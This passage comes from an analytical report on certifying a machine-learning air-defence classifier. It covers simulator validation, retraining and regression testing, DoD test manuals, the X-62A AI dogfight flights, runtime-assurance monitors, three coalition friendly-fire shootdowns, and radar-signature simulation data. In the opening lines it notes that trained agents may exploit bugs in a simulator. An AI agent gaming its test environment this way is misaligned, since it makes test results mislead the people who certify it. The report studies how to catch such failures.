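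A second simulator, built independently, is another check, because a trick that depends on a bug in one program should fail in the other. However, Morgenstein (2026) points out in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that settings tuned to match a real robot in one simulator may not carry over to another. An agent might therefore fail in the second simulator only because nobody has tuned that simulator. Testers can also take an agent that already works in reality and run it in the simulator. This check ranked the simulators well in a secondary test by Singh, but his main tests of whether any check could rank them well were inconclusive. The decisive test is to run the finished agent on the real equipment.

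### Retraining after the tests

Test results describe only the version of the software that the testers ran. Developers may have good reason to retrain a classifier later, for instance to recognize a helicopter an ally has just bought. But retraining can change weights (the numbers that determine a network's output) throughout the network, which can alter the labels it gives to unrelated aircraft. Engineers therefore cannot trace what the change affects and retest only that, as they often can with conventional software.

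Even a small update may not be safe. In Singh's experiments, just 20 steps of fine-tuning made a simulator stop producing walking controllers. Repeating the training on the same data can also produce a different model, because training involves chance. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled systems, requires test planners to allow for this.

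Testers can expose a harmful change with a regression test, in which they run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare the results case by case. Comparing only the totals can miss the harm. Suppose each version mislabels 18 of 2,000 simulated friendly helicopters, or 0.9%, which is within the 1% limit. The old version's errors are spread evenly across three types of helicopter, while the new version's all fall on one. With about 667 runs for each type, the new version mislabels 2.7% of that type, up from 0.9%, which matters to the ally that flies it.

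Some systems keep learning after they enter service, so their behaviour changes without a new release. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems describes test results for such systems as a "snapshot". In its example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which might later keep it off good ground. A system can also forget rare but important situations if it spends most of its time in ordinary ones. An air-defence classifier that kept learning through a quiet year of friendly traffic might get worse at recognising an attack.

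A regression test before release isn't enough for systems that keep learning in service. Testers would have to repeat the test during service, unless commanders switched learning off and accepted only tested updates. Switching learning off is better for the air-defence unit, because its operators need to know which version of the software the test evidence covers.

A frozen classifier can still become out of date through drift, as conditions change from those in its training data. An enemy might change tactics, or an ally might coat its helicopters with radar-absorbing material. Engineers can look for drift without knowing the correct labels by comparing recent inputs with the training data, but this doesn't tell them whether the classifier's labels are now wrong. They also need equipment to record the classifier's inputs and outputs, which the unit might not otherwise need.

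### DoD Manual 5000.101

The manual took effect on 9 December 2024. Its main safeguard is a set of test data that the developers never see. It distinguishes four datasets:

| Dataset | Purpose | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Developers, with access for testers |
| Validation | Checking progress and adjusting the training settings | Developers, with access for testers |
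| Test | Measuring the finished model | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Judging performance in operations | Testers only |

"Validation" here has its machine-learning meaning, which is unrelated to validating a simulation. The independent dataset must not share any examples with the other three. It must represent real operations and include out-of-distribution samples, meaning examples unlike those in the training data. For the air-defence classifier, these might be helicopters over snow when all the training flights were over grass.

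At first, withholding the test data stops developers from tuning the classifier to it. But each time a version fails, they learn something about the hidden data, even if nobody tells them which cases it got wrong. A pass on the tenth submission is therefore weaker evidence than a pass on the first. The Department of Defense expects the independent dataset to grow over time, which helps if testers reserve some of the new cases for testing each new version.

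A more serious weakness is that the independent dataset may contain synthetic data, and the manual doesn't require that data to come from a different simulator than the training data. In the example of the smooth noise, testers could generate thousands of new helicopter tracks, share none of them with the developers, and still reproduce the artefact in every one. To catch it, testers need real recordings, or at least a simulator that the developers haven't used.

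The Department of Defense manual also suggests judging whether test data are adequate by measuring how much they differ from the training data and whether they contain the combinations of features that occur in real operations. It sets no formula or minimum score for either measure. Any measure of difference depends on what the testers choose to compare. For example, two tracks can have nearly the same speed and altitude but differ in the detail that the classifier uses.

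Test plans must state when and how often developers train the model, including during the tests, and what regression testing follows. The programme manager must set criteria for when a fielded system needs further testing. The test organisations must support monitoring that detects drift promptly and ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. These requirements are a sensible way to handle retraining, although under the manual each programme decides how much change requires a new test.

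The Department of Defense refers testers to the same simulation accreditation rules that apply to conventional software and tells them to concentrate on how faithfully the simulated environment represents the system's performance and surroundings. It does not separately require them to show that a learned component gives the same output for a simulated input as for the matching real one. It should require this comparison for learned systems.

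The manual also excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It therefore covers the air-defence classifier but not an agent that learned to fly or steer a radar by reinforcement learning, even though that agent's training gives it the most opportunity to exploit a simulator.

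### The 2025 guidebooks

The two guidebooks the Pentagon issued in 2025 do not close this gap. Both offer advice on developmental testing but set no rules for operational tests. The February guidebook, on AI-enabled systems, covers reinforcement learning briefly and leaves fuller coverage, along with generative AI, to later releases. The September guidebook, on autonomous systems, covers machines that act physically in the world, however they learned to act. It excludes decision aids that don't act physically, such as the air-defence software.

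They also differ in how much they expect from simulation. In February, the Department of Defense said simulation was necessary because live trials can't cover enough cases, but warned that validating it could be a long and expensive project of its own. It also said that the methods in its guidebook on modelling and simulation can't validate regions with no live data where the system's behaviour may be highly nonlinear, meaning that a small change in input can cause a large change in output. For a learned classifier, that rules out most of the extrapolation that might be acceptable for a radar's range.

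The same guidebook says learned models are themselves subject to verification, validation and accreditation under the general instruction for simulations. It leaves the procedures to the armed services, none of which had published any for machine-learning models at the time. This makes it harder to distinguish accrediting a simulation from certifying the system inside it. A programme could have an "accredited" classifier tested in an accredited simulation, and an official would have to check what each accreditation covered.

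The September guidebook is closer to a catalogue of methods, with the costs and limits of each. One method searches automatically for conditions where small changes sharply alter the system's behaviour, which helps testers decide where to run live trials. For the air-defence classifier, such a search might find that labels become unstable below 70 metres, and testers would then have reason to ask the allies for flights in that range. The Department of Defense acknowledges that the search works only if the simulation is already representative. The guidebook also discusses the "reality gap", which arises when a simulated environment fails to reproduce the uncertainties and interactions of the real one.

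### AI agents in the X-62A

The best-known military attempt to cross that gap began in August 2020, when DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held a tournament of dogfights between AI agents flying simulated F-16s. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes the agent that came second, which also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. The human also flew in the simulator, so the result did not show how the agent would perform in a real aircraft.

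The first real flights followed in December 2022, in the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), four organisations flew their own agents over several days, using simulated weapons against simulated opponents. The programme skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft. Its manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he said were to be expected. The announcement does not describe those differences, although they would be the most useful result for accrediting such a simulator.

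The team had made 21 flights by September 2023, when the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a pilot on board. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the dogfights started with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose passes, with the aircraft coming within 2,000 feet (about 610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots could disconnect the AI, but never had to during the dogfights.

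Over the same 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, nearly 5,000 per flight on average. Officials told reporters that engineers sometimes uploaded new software while the jet was in the air (Defense News, *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet*, 2024). Changing the software this often was a good way to improve the agents, but it meant that the flights tested different versions, so a certifying official could not pool them to estimate how reliable the final version was.

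The officials also declined to say how often the AI won. Hefron told Defense News that the flights were meant to show that the team could test such agents safely in a demanding environment. They are good evidence of that, but much weaker evidence of how well the simulator had predicted the agents' performance, because nobody has published the simulator and flight results side by side.

An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory called it "critical" to fly agents after training them in simulation, to check how live flight differs. The X-62A's safety system lets the team update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours, but few weapons programmes can repeat the comparison that quickly.

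The X-62A tests also left out some of the hardest parts of the problem. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the aircraft did not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The air-defence classifier depends on real radar echoes, so the X-62A results are weak evidence about whether it would still work when moved from simulation to the real world. Two later programmes, AIR and VENOM, are meant to go further. AIR is to study several agents working with incomplete information, and VENOM is to use F-16s in their operational configuration as test aircraft. Their results will matter for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets designed to fly with crewed fighters, because those jets will have to find real opponents with real sensors.

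### Narrowing the gap

Defenders of simulation can accept that an accreditation for conventional software doesn't automatically extend to a learned system, but argue that engineers have ways to close the gap. One way is domain randomisation, or varying the simulation's details from run to run. If the noise is sometimes smooth and sometimes rough for every kind of aircraft, a classifier can't use smoothness to recognise a friendly one. Testers can use the same variations to see how easily the classifier's labels change.

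Randomising a simulation during training protects only against errors that lie within the variations. The Department of Defense warns that engineers need expert knowledge to set realistic ranges and that careless randomisation can introduce biases. A deeper limit is that varying a model's coefficients does not add physics the model leaves out. Maloney and colleagues varied the fluid coefficients in their fish simulation by up to 20% during training, but every variant still calculated thrust from instantaneous speed alone, so the agent could not have learned from them that a real wake makes a slow stroke different from a flutter.

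Repeatedly comparing a simulator with reality can reveal errors in factors that nobody thought to vary. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes a way to automate this search. A second program, called a critic, looks for places where the simulator is wrong, and training then concentrates on them. In one demonstration, an agent had to cross a narrow passage with complicated winds, which the initial data hardly covered. The critic identified the passage, and the corrected simulator then predicted the winds accurately. But these experiments were run on a computer, where researchers could collect more data wherever they needed it. An air-defence unit can't send an ally's helicopter into every condition that a critic picks out, especially 30 metres above a forest.

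If engineers use data from repeated flights to correct the simulation, they may not use the same data to validate it. Each retrained version of the classifier also needs fresh evidence. The comparison works best if the engineers eventually freeze both the simulator and the classifier and reserve a final set of flights for the test.

Another approach is to limit what the learned component can do. Maloney and colleagues had the fish's agent choose the settings of a rhythm generator that could not exceed the frequencies at which they had fitted the fluid model. The simulator therefore had to be good enough only for movements the agent could make. The agent worked on the real fish without further tuning, even though the simulated motor was a poor match for the real one. However, it came within 5 centimetres of a stationary target on only 11 of 22 attempts.

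Runtime assurance applies the same idea while a system operates. A separate, conventional program monitors the system and intervenes before it breaks a fixed limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of one such program on the X-62A in September 2024. The program continually calculates whether the aircraft could still return safely to normal flight, and as the margin shrinks it blends more of a backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands. It kept the aircraft within its limits on altitude, acceleration and position in all 14 test scenarios over five flights, even when the pilot tried to break them. A human was flying, so the tests did not show how the program would handle a learned agent's commands. Its safety guarantee also depends on an adequate model of the aircraft.

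Runtime assurance reduces what testers have to prove about the learned component in simulation. The air-defence software could include a fixed rule that blocks any recommendation to engage an aircraft that has just returned a valid IFF reply. Testers could verify that rule as ordinary software, whatever the classifier had learned. But the rule would not protect a friendly helicopter whose IFF equipment had failed, which is when the operator would depend most on the classifier's label.

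## Friendly-fire cases in coalition operations

In March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet over Kuwait, killing both airmen. The jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had failed without the crew's knowledge. Two later incidents also help show what a test of the air-defence software would have to contain. A US cruiser shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in 2024, and Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es in 2026.

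None of these cases is evidence about modern machine learning. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, includes the Patriot shootdowns of the Tornado and a US Navy jet, and lists The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) under both. But the Patriot identified missiles by criteria that people had programmed, and nothing made public about the two later incidents suggests that a learned classifier was involved. The air-defence unit is similar to these cases because its classifier works alongside IFF, data links, and people who have very little time to decide.

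### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, it had just begun its descent, at about 5,500 metres. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. They interrogated the track by IFF, got no reply and fired in self-defence.

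The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British Board of Inquiry, which found eight contributory factors, including the Patriot system's criteria for classifying missiles. Its computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base. The Board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

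Broad criteria help a battery recognise a real anti-radiation missile, which might otherwise destroy it. The risk these criteria pose to friendly aircraft depends on how many are flying nearby. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that gives the Pentagon independent advice, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days. It put the ratio at 4,000 friendly to one enemy.

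Suppose the air-defence unit worked in such traffic, and its 1% limit on labelling friendly helicopters hostile applied to all friendly aircraft. A classifier that recognised every attacker but mislabelled 1% of friendly aircraft would give 40 false alarms for each real one, so only one in 41 of its hostile labels would be correct. In a simulated test with equal numbers of friendly and hostile tracks, about 99% of its hostile labels would be correct. Operators who had practised on that mix would learn to trust hostile labels, even though nearly all of them would be wrong in the field.

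The Tornado's IFF failure was hard to notice. Ground crew had checked its encrypted mode, Mode 4, before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. Yet the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had responded to any interrogation during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that might give no cockpit warning. Crews had a procedure for returning without IFF, but they could use it only if they knew the equipment had failed.

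Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, Mode 1. The battery could interrogate in Mode 4, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Board counted this as another contributory factor, although a power failure in the Tornado might well have disabled both modes.

The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, so the crew contacted their battalion headquarters by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and did not see the wider picture of the airspace. The Board believed that this picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. It also suspected that the poor communications had made it harder for the battery to obtain the Mode 1 codes.

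One late shipment may therefore have weakened two safeguards. This matters for anyone who estimates how often failures coincide. If the link is down on one day in 100 and the codes are missing on one day in 100, and the two are unrelated, both happen together on one day in 10,000. If the codes are missing *because* the link is down, both happen together on one day in 100. (The figures are invented.)

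The crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, puts the time from the first classification to the aircraft's destruction at three minutes. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it had concentrated on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A test that scores one label per flight would miss such a change, so testers of the air-defence software should record how the label changes during an approach and when the operator acts on it.

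US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, held its own investigation. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. A constructive simulation whose simulated operators always obey the rules could therefore have reproduced this shootdown.

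### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Three American F-15E fighters went down in Kuwait during the US campaign against Iran, just after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026 (11:03 p.m. on 1 March, US Eastern time). All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command's statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses". Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time.

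That wording suggests missiles fired from the ground, but later reports pointed to a fighter. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* recounts that the Wall Street Journal's sources said a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 might have fired three missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited its own sources as saying that at least one such aircraft was involved, while Central Command declined to comment. Janes, a defence publisher, called the Journal's claim uncorroborated.

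The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relays more of the Journal's account, in which an anonymous source said Kuwaiti forces were already on edge when their radar detected jets flying towards them. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) puts that attack shortly before 10 a.m. on 1 March, so about 21 hours earlier. The attack makes nervousness plausible, but the description comes from an anonymous source, not an investigation.

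No official finding on the cause is public. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, wrote in late September that the misidentification had still not been fully explained. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses without giving a reason. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury Lead Inspector General Report to the United States Congress* (2026) lists "regionally integrated air defense networks" among the elements of the campaign. This describes an arrangement between allies but does not establish whether the Kuwaiti shooter had the F-15Es' positions that morning or whether the jets' IFF was working.

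Even without an established cause, the incident has two lessons for testers. The shooter belonged to an ally, whichever weapon it used, so American certification of American air-defence software would not have prevented the loss. A test of how the air-defence unit operates beside three allies should include their weapons as possible sources of friendly fire, as well as their aircraft as possible victims.

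The incident involved three aircraft, so the mistakes are unlikely to have been unrelated. If a classifier mislabels 1% of friendly aircraft and its errors are independent, it will mislabel all three aircraft in a formation one time in a million. If the errors share a cause, such as the same unfamiliar direction of approach, the figure could be close to one in 100. Testers who simulate aircraft one at a time and report only the average error rate would miss this difference.

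### USS Gettysburg

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was escorting the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea when it shot down one of the carrier's F/A-18s on 22 December 2024. The ship and the aircraft belonged to the same navy and strike group, so differences between allies cannot explain the mistake.

Hours earlier, the group had made its first attack on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis responded with a volley of drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The jets defending the group were then ordered back to the carrier.

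The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) lists several things that went wrong as the jets flew back: a shift change in the room where the cruiser's crew control its weapons, a helicopter landing that reduced the ship's radar coverage, an IFF malfunction, and a radar fault on the E-2D aircraft monitoring the group's airspace. The cruiser's crew had also not properly understood the plan for the jets' return.

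According to The Washington Times (2025), the incoming shift did not know about the IFF malfunction and saw the jets as unknown contacts, although "multiple data points" should have identified them as friendly. The cruiser fired at two of them. The crew of the first ejected just before the missile struck, and the second missile deactivated before it reached its target.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators found Link 16, the data link between the ships and the jets, had "noticeably degraded" and suffered regular outages. The strike group had also left repeated IFF failures largely unaddressed for weeks. A Navy spokesman told Task & Purpose that the cruiser also had a deficiency in its Precise Participant Location and Identification system, which lets units report their own position and identity. Those reports travel over Link 16, so a poor link would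 also have undermined this substitute for IFF.

Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* recounts that the ship's watch team did not clearly understand which identification functions were working. Operators will treat a missing IFF reply as a warning if they believe the system works, but as meaningless if they know it is broken.

The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), puts more weight on people than on equipment. It cites too little integrated training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for sailors speaking up when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. According to a news account republished by Ubiratã Online, the investigators considered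 the decisions to shoot wrong given all the information available to the captain. The Patriot crew had followed their rules, but Gettysburg's crew had evidence that could have corrected the error.

That account also mentions an incident between allies in the same conflict. In February 2024, a German warship mistakenly targeted an American MQ-9 drone, but a fault in the ship's radar system kept its missiles from reaching the drone. Testers who counted only aircraft lost would record both that engagement and the one involving Gettysburg's second missile as harmless. Testers should instead count every decision to fire on a friendly aircraft as a failure.

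### The cases side by side

| | Tornado, 2003 | F-15Es, 2026 | F/A-18, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform and shooter | British jet; US Patriot battery | Three US jets; Kuwaiti forces, reportedly one F/A-18 | US Navy jet; US cruiser Gettysburg |
| Classification error | Computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile | Shooter took friendly jets for hostile; reason not public | Crew saw unknown contacts and judged them hostile |
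| IFF state | Tornado's equipment failed unnoticed; battery had no Mode 1 codes | Not public | Ship's system malfunctioned; new shift unaware |
| Link state | Radio relay only; no wider air picture | Not public | Link 16 degraded, with regular outages |
| Human decision | Fired within the rules after about a minute | Fired; reasoning not public | Fired despite evidence that the jets were friendly |
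| Could a simulation have shown the failure beforehand? | Probably, for the classification rule; less surely for the crew | Impossible to judge without a cause | Partly, if a real watch team had taken part |

A simple simulation would have been enough to test for the Patriot error. The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem. Testers could have run that route through the Patriot's classification criteria with the IFF reply switched off, without a detailed model of the radar, and checked whether the aircraft appeared as a missile. By 2005, US evaluators thought they needed hardware-in-the-loop simulation to evaluate a whole Patriot battalion, and they wanted the simulated targets to include friendly aircraft.

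Predicting the crew's response would have been harder. A simulated operator can follow the rules of engagement, but only real crews could show how strongly their training inclined them to trust the symbol. Reproducing the Gettysburg case would have required a virtual test with a real watch team. The testers would have had to break the IFF, change the shift halfway through and leave it to the outgoing sailors to mention the fault. Briefing everyone on the equipment first would have removed the condition that mattered, which was that the incoming watch might not know about the fault.

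### Are such scenarios obvious only in hindsight?

A sceptic could answer that the right scenario is easy to write once an inquiry has listed the causes. The British ministry said the Tornado's loss resulted from "unique circumstances" (FlightGlobal, 2004). Caplin (2004), then a defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Before the war, a tester would have faced thousands of possible combinations of faults, routes and crews, with no reason to single out this one.

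Hindsight distorts judgement here. Defense Opinion's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* calls the Kuwait shootdown a "predictable outcome", though no investigation has published a cause. It is hard to see how anyone can know it was predictable before knowing why it happened.

Tests that draw their scenarios at random from ordinary traffic are likely to miss friendly-fire incidents because such incidents are rare. The Defense Science Board counted two incidents in which Patriots fired at coalition aircraft during 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. A simulation of 2,000 random flights from that traffic would have had only about a 9% chance of including at least one.

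Testers can set up rare failures deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur. For the air-defence unit, they could set the aircraft's IFF equipment, the unit's own interrogator and the data link each to working or failed. That makes eight combinations, so 2,000 runs with friendly aircraft would allow 250 for each. If the classifier labelled 2% of friendly aircraft hostile when all three had failed, the testers would have a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one such error in those 250 runs. They would also need a matching set of runs with real attackers, because software that never recommended firing would otherwise pass.

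Drawing up that list does not require foreseeing a particular accident, and much of the information for it existed before each of the two explained shootdowns. The Defense Science Board found the poor performance of Mode 4 in Iraq "not exactly a surprise", since many training exercises had already shown it. There was a procedure for flying home without IFF, which shows that planners expected the equipment to fail sometimes. The Patriot battery's crew knew that it was missing communications equipment, and Gettysburg had already had weeks of faults.

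This reply is stronger than the objection, but it covers only the kinds of failure that someone thinks to include. The Tornado's IFF fault probably set off no cockpit warning. If a simulation had assumed that every IFF failure does, the crew in it would have followed the failure procedure and might have landed safely, and the testers would have concluded that the procedure worked. A test list based only on equipment would have omitted Gettysburg's change of shift.

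Tests with deliberate failures show only what happens once the equipment has failed. To estimate how many friendly aircraft the unit would endanger in a month, officials would also need to know how often IFF and the link fail together, which they would have to learn from maintenance records and exercises.

Even a clear result might not have led to repairs. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that Mode 4's known weakness had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix, and Gettysburg's strike group kept operating with faults it had already seen. A certifying official has more leverage than a maintenance report, because if the classifier did badly with both IFF and the link down, the official could withhold the certificate for those conditions until the software stopped recommending engagements in them. The unit would then have to accept a greater risk from a real missile whenever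 both systems failed.

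## Coverage of allied and non-standard platforms

Testers can simulate failures of the IFF equipment and the data link whenever they like, but every run also needs a simulated aircraft whose radar signature matches the real one's. Engineers usually have measurements to work from for their own country's helicopters, but they may have few or none for an ally's. This casts doubt on the argument's third premise, that the tests cover the platforms the software will encounter, including non-standard ones.

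### Measuring and computing a signature

The basic measure of how strongly an object reflects radar is its radar cross-section. Engineers define it as an area,

σ = 4πR² × (S_echo / S_in),

where S_in is the power per square metre that reaches the object, S_echo is the power per square metre that returns to the radar, and R is the distance between them, which must be large compared with the object. A large aircraft can have a small cross-section if its surfaces deflect the beam away from the radar.

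To measure a signature, engineers mount the aircraft or a scale model on a turntable, either outdoors or in a chamber with radar-absorbing walls. They record the echo at each angle and frequency, and calibrate the equipment with a metal sphere whose cross-section they can calculate. They can also fly the aircraft past an instrumented radar, which records echoes from the moving rotors but gives the engineers less control over the angle.

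A single radar cross-section rarely identifies a type of aircraft, so recognition systems also use where on the object the echo comes from. *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* (2026) explains that long-range radars commonly compress the echo into a range profile, a graph of its strength along the line of sight. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes from a moving antenna into a two-dimensional image. Most of the experiments described below use SAR images of ground vehicles or ships, so they are indirect evidence about helicopters in flight.

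The signature changes quickly with aspect, the direction from which the radar sees the object. Suppose a radar with a wavelength of 3 centimetres observes a helicopter with two strongly reflecting parts that lie 15 metres apart across the line of sight. Turning the helicopter by an angle θ (in radians) changes the difference between the two round-trip distances by about 2 × 15 × θ metres. When that change equals one wavelength, the echoes have gone from reinforcing each other to cancelling and back. This takes a turn of 0.03/30 = 0.001 radians, or about 0.06 degrees, so the total echo can rise and fall more than a dozen times within one degree.

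Range profiles and images are steadier, but they also depend on the angle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks to recognise 40 types of civilian vehicle and varied the angle at which the radar looks down (the depression angle). Networks trained at one angle labelled 83–89% of images correctly at that angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help.

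*High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* found on three datasets that classifiers do better if they receive the aspect angle as an input. The air-defence unit could estimate this angle from a track's direction of movement. That works for a jet, but not for a helicopter that is hovering or flying sideways.

*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux et al., 2026) lists other things that change a signature, including a vehicle's turrets, doors and removable fuel tanks. The radar's frequency, bandwidth and noise also matter, so one ally cannot simply copy another's reference library into a different radar. Ground reflections matter too, especially for a helicopter at 30 metres.

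These factors multiply. For ten vehicles, Camus and colleagues simulated a view every half-degree around the vehicle at three depression angles, or 720 × 3 × 10 = 21,600 images. Thirty versions of the ground brought the total to 648,000, which doesn't include variations such as a turned turret or a missing fuel tank. The team considers it infeasible to measure enough real cases to cover all the variation.

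Engineers can compute a signature in two main ways. Full-wave methods solve the equations of electromagnetism for the whole object, which is accurate but very slow. Ray methods follow the radar beam as it bounces between surfaces and calculate the reflection from the last one. Salsa, the ray-based simulator that Camus and colleagues used, produced the 21,600 images in about seven minutes on one graphics card. Both methods need a three-dimensional model of the object and the properties of its materials. If an ally's helicopter has a secret absorbent coating, engineers have to guess its properties, and using a more accurate method will not correct a wrong guess.

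### When both sides fly the same type

Even a perfect signature library identifies only the type of aircraft, and both sides may fly that type. France and Iraq, opponents in the 1991 Gulf War, both had the Mirage F1.

Suppose an ally flies 40 helicopters of one type, the enemy flies 10 of the same type, and the IFF equipment has failed on two of the ally's. Twelve helicopters then give no valid reply, and even a perfect classifier would identify all twelve as the same type. Treating that type as friendly would clear ten attackers, while treating it as hostile would endanger two friendly crews. The unit would have to tell the helicopters apart by flight plan, behaviour or reports from allies, and much of that information arrives over the data link.

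The ally's helicopters may carry distinctive antennas or fuel tanks. A classifier could use those differences, but reference data are least likely to include them. Crews also add and remove such equipment, and the enemy can copy it.

### Why allied data are missing

Signature data are sensitive because the measurements that would help an allied battery recognise a helicopter also show an enemy the directions from which that helicopter is easiest to detect. A country therefore has the most reason to protect the data for its stealthiest aircraft, which are also the hardest for an ally to model without help.

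An ally may be willing to share secret data but lack the authority to do so. Governments usually release such data to a named recipient for a stated purpose, and the recipient normally needs the owner's consent to pass them on. Permission to load a signature into a battery's library might not cover giving it to the contractor that trains the classifier. If the ally later withdraws its permission, engineers can delete the signature from the library, but they cannot easily remove what a neural network has learned from it without retraining the network.

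Commercial rights can also prevent sharing, because the manufacturer may own the detailed three-dimensional model and the country that bought the helicopter may have no right to pass it on. The alternative is to measure a real helicopter, which takes it out of service and occupies a specialised facility. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), a study for DOT&E, found that US electronic-warfare test facilities were fully booked all year and had little capacity for follow-up tests when a system changed. An ally that fits new rotor blades may have to wait to have the helicopter measured again.

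Public research has the same shortage. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, calls the narrow range of target types in current datasets a critical limitation.

### Training on simulated images and testing on measured ones

If computed signatures were good enough, the air-defence unit could manage without most of the missing measurements. Researchers have checked this by training networks on simulated images and testing them on measured ones. The measured images usually come from MSTAR, a public American collection from the 1990s that shows ten military vehicles. Networks trained on MSTAR's own measured images label about 99% of its test images correctly.

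In 2019, the US Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE, a dataset of 1,345 image pairs covering ten vehicle types. Each pair matches a measured image with a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same angle. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) describes how the laboratory made the images. In one common test, which *IRASNet* (2024) also used, researchers train a network on the 806 simulated images at depression angles of 14 to 16 degrees and test it on the 539 measured images at 17 degrees.

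*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best results on SAMPLE reached almost 95% accuracy, but that accuracy fell to 66% in a slightly less favourable test. SAMPLE shows each vehicle from only 70 of the 360 degrees around it, and its creators used detailed knowledge of the vehicles to tune the simulations. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), an earlier paper by part of the same French team, adds that SAMPLE's creators shifted each measured image to line up with its simulated partner. Nobody could do that in the field, because choosing the partner requires knowing what the vehicle is. The French team works for a company that develops competing simulators, so it has an interest in criticising SAMPLE, but the criticism is sound.

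In their own, harder test, they took one ready-made 3D model of each MSTAR vehicle from the internet, assigned generic materials, and tuned neither the models nor the materials to the real vehicles. They tested on measured images from all directions, including variants of two vehicles. The table combines their 2025 and 2026 results.

| Simulated training images | Correct labels on measured images |
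|---|---|
| MOCEM simulator | 80.6% |
| Salsa simulator | 86.4% |
| Both simulators | 87.9% |
| Salsa, no reflections between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
| Salsa, flat ground | 79.4% |
| Salsa, one type of rough ground (nine tried) | 82.3–86.4% |
| Salsa, all nine types of rough ground | 87% |
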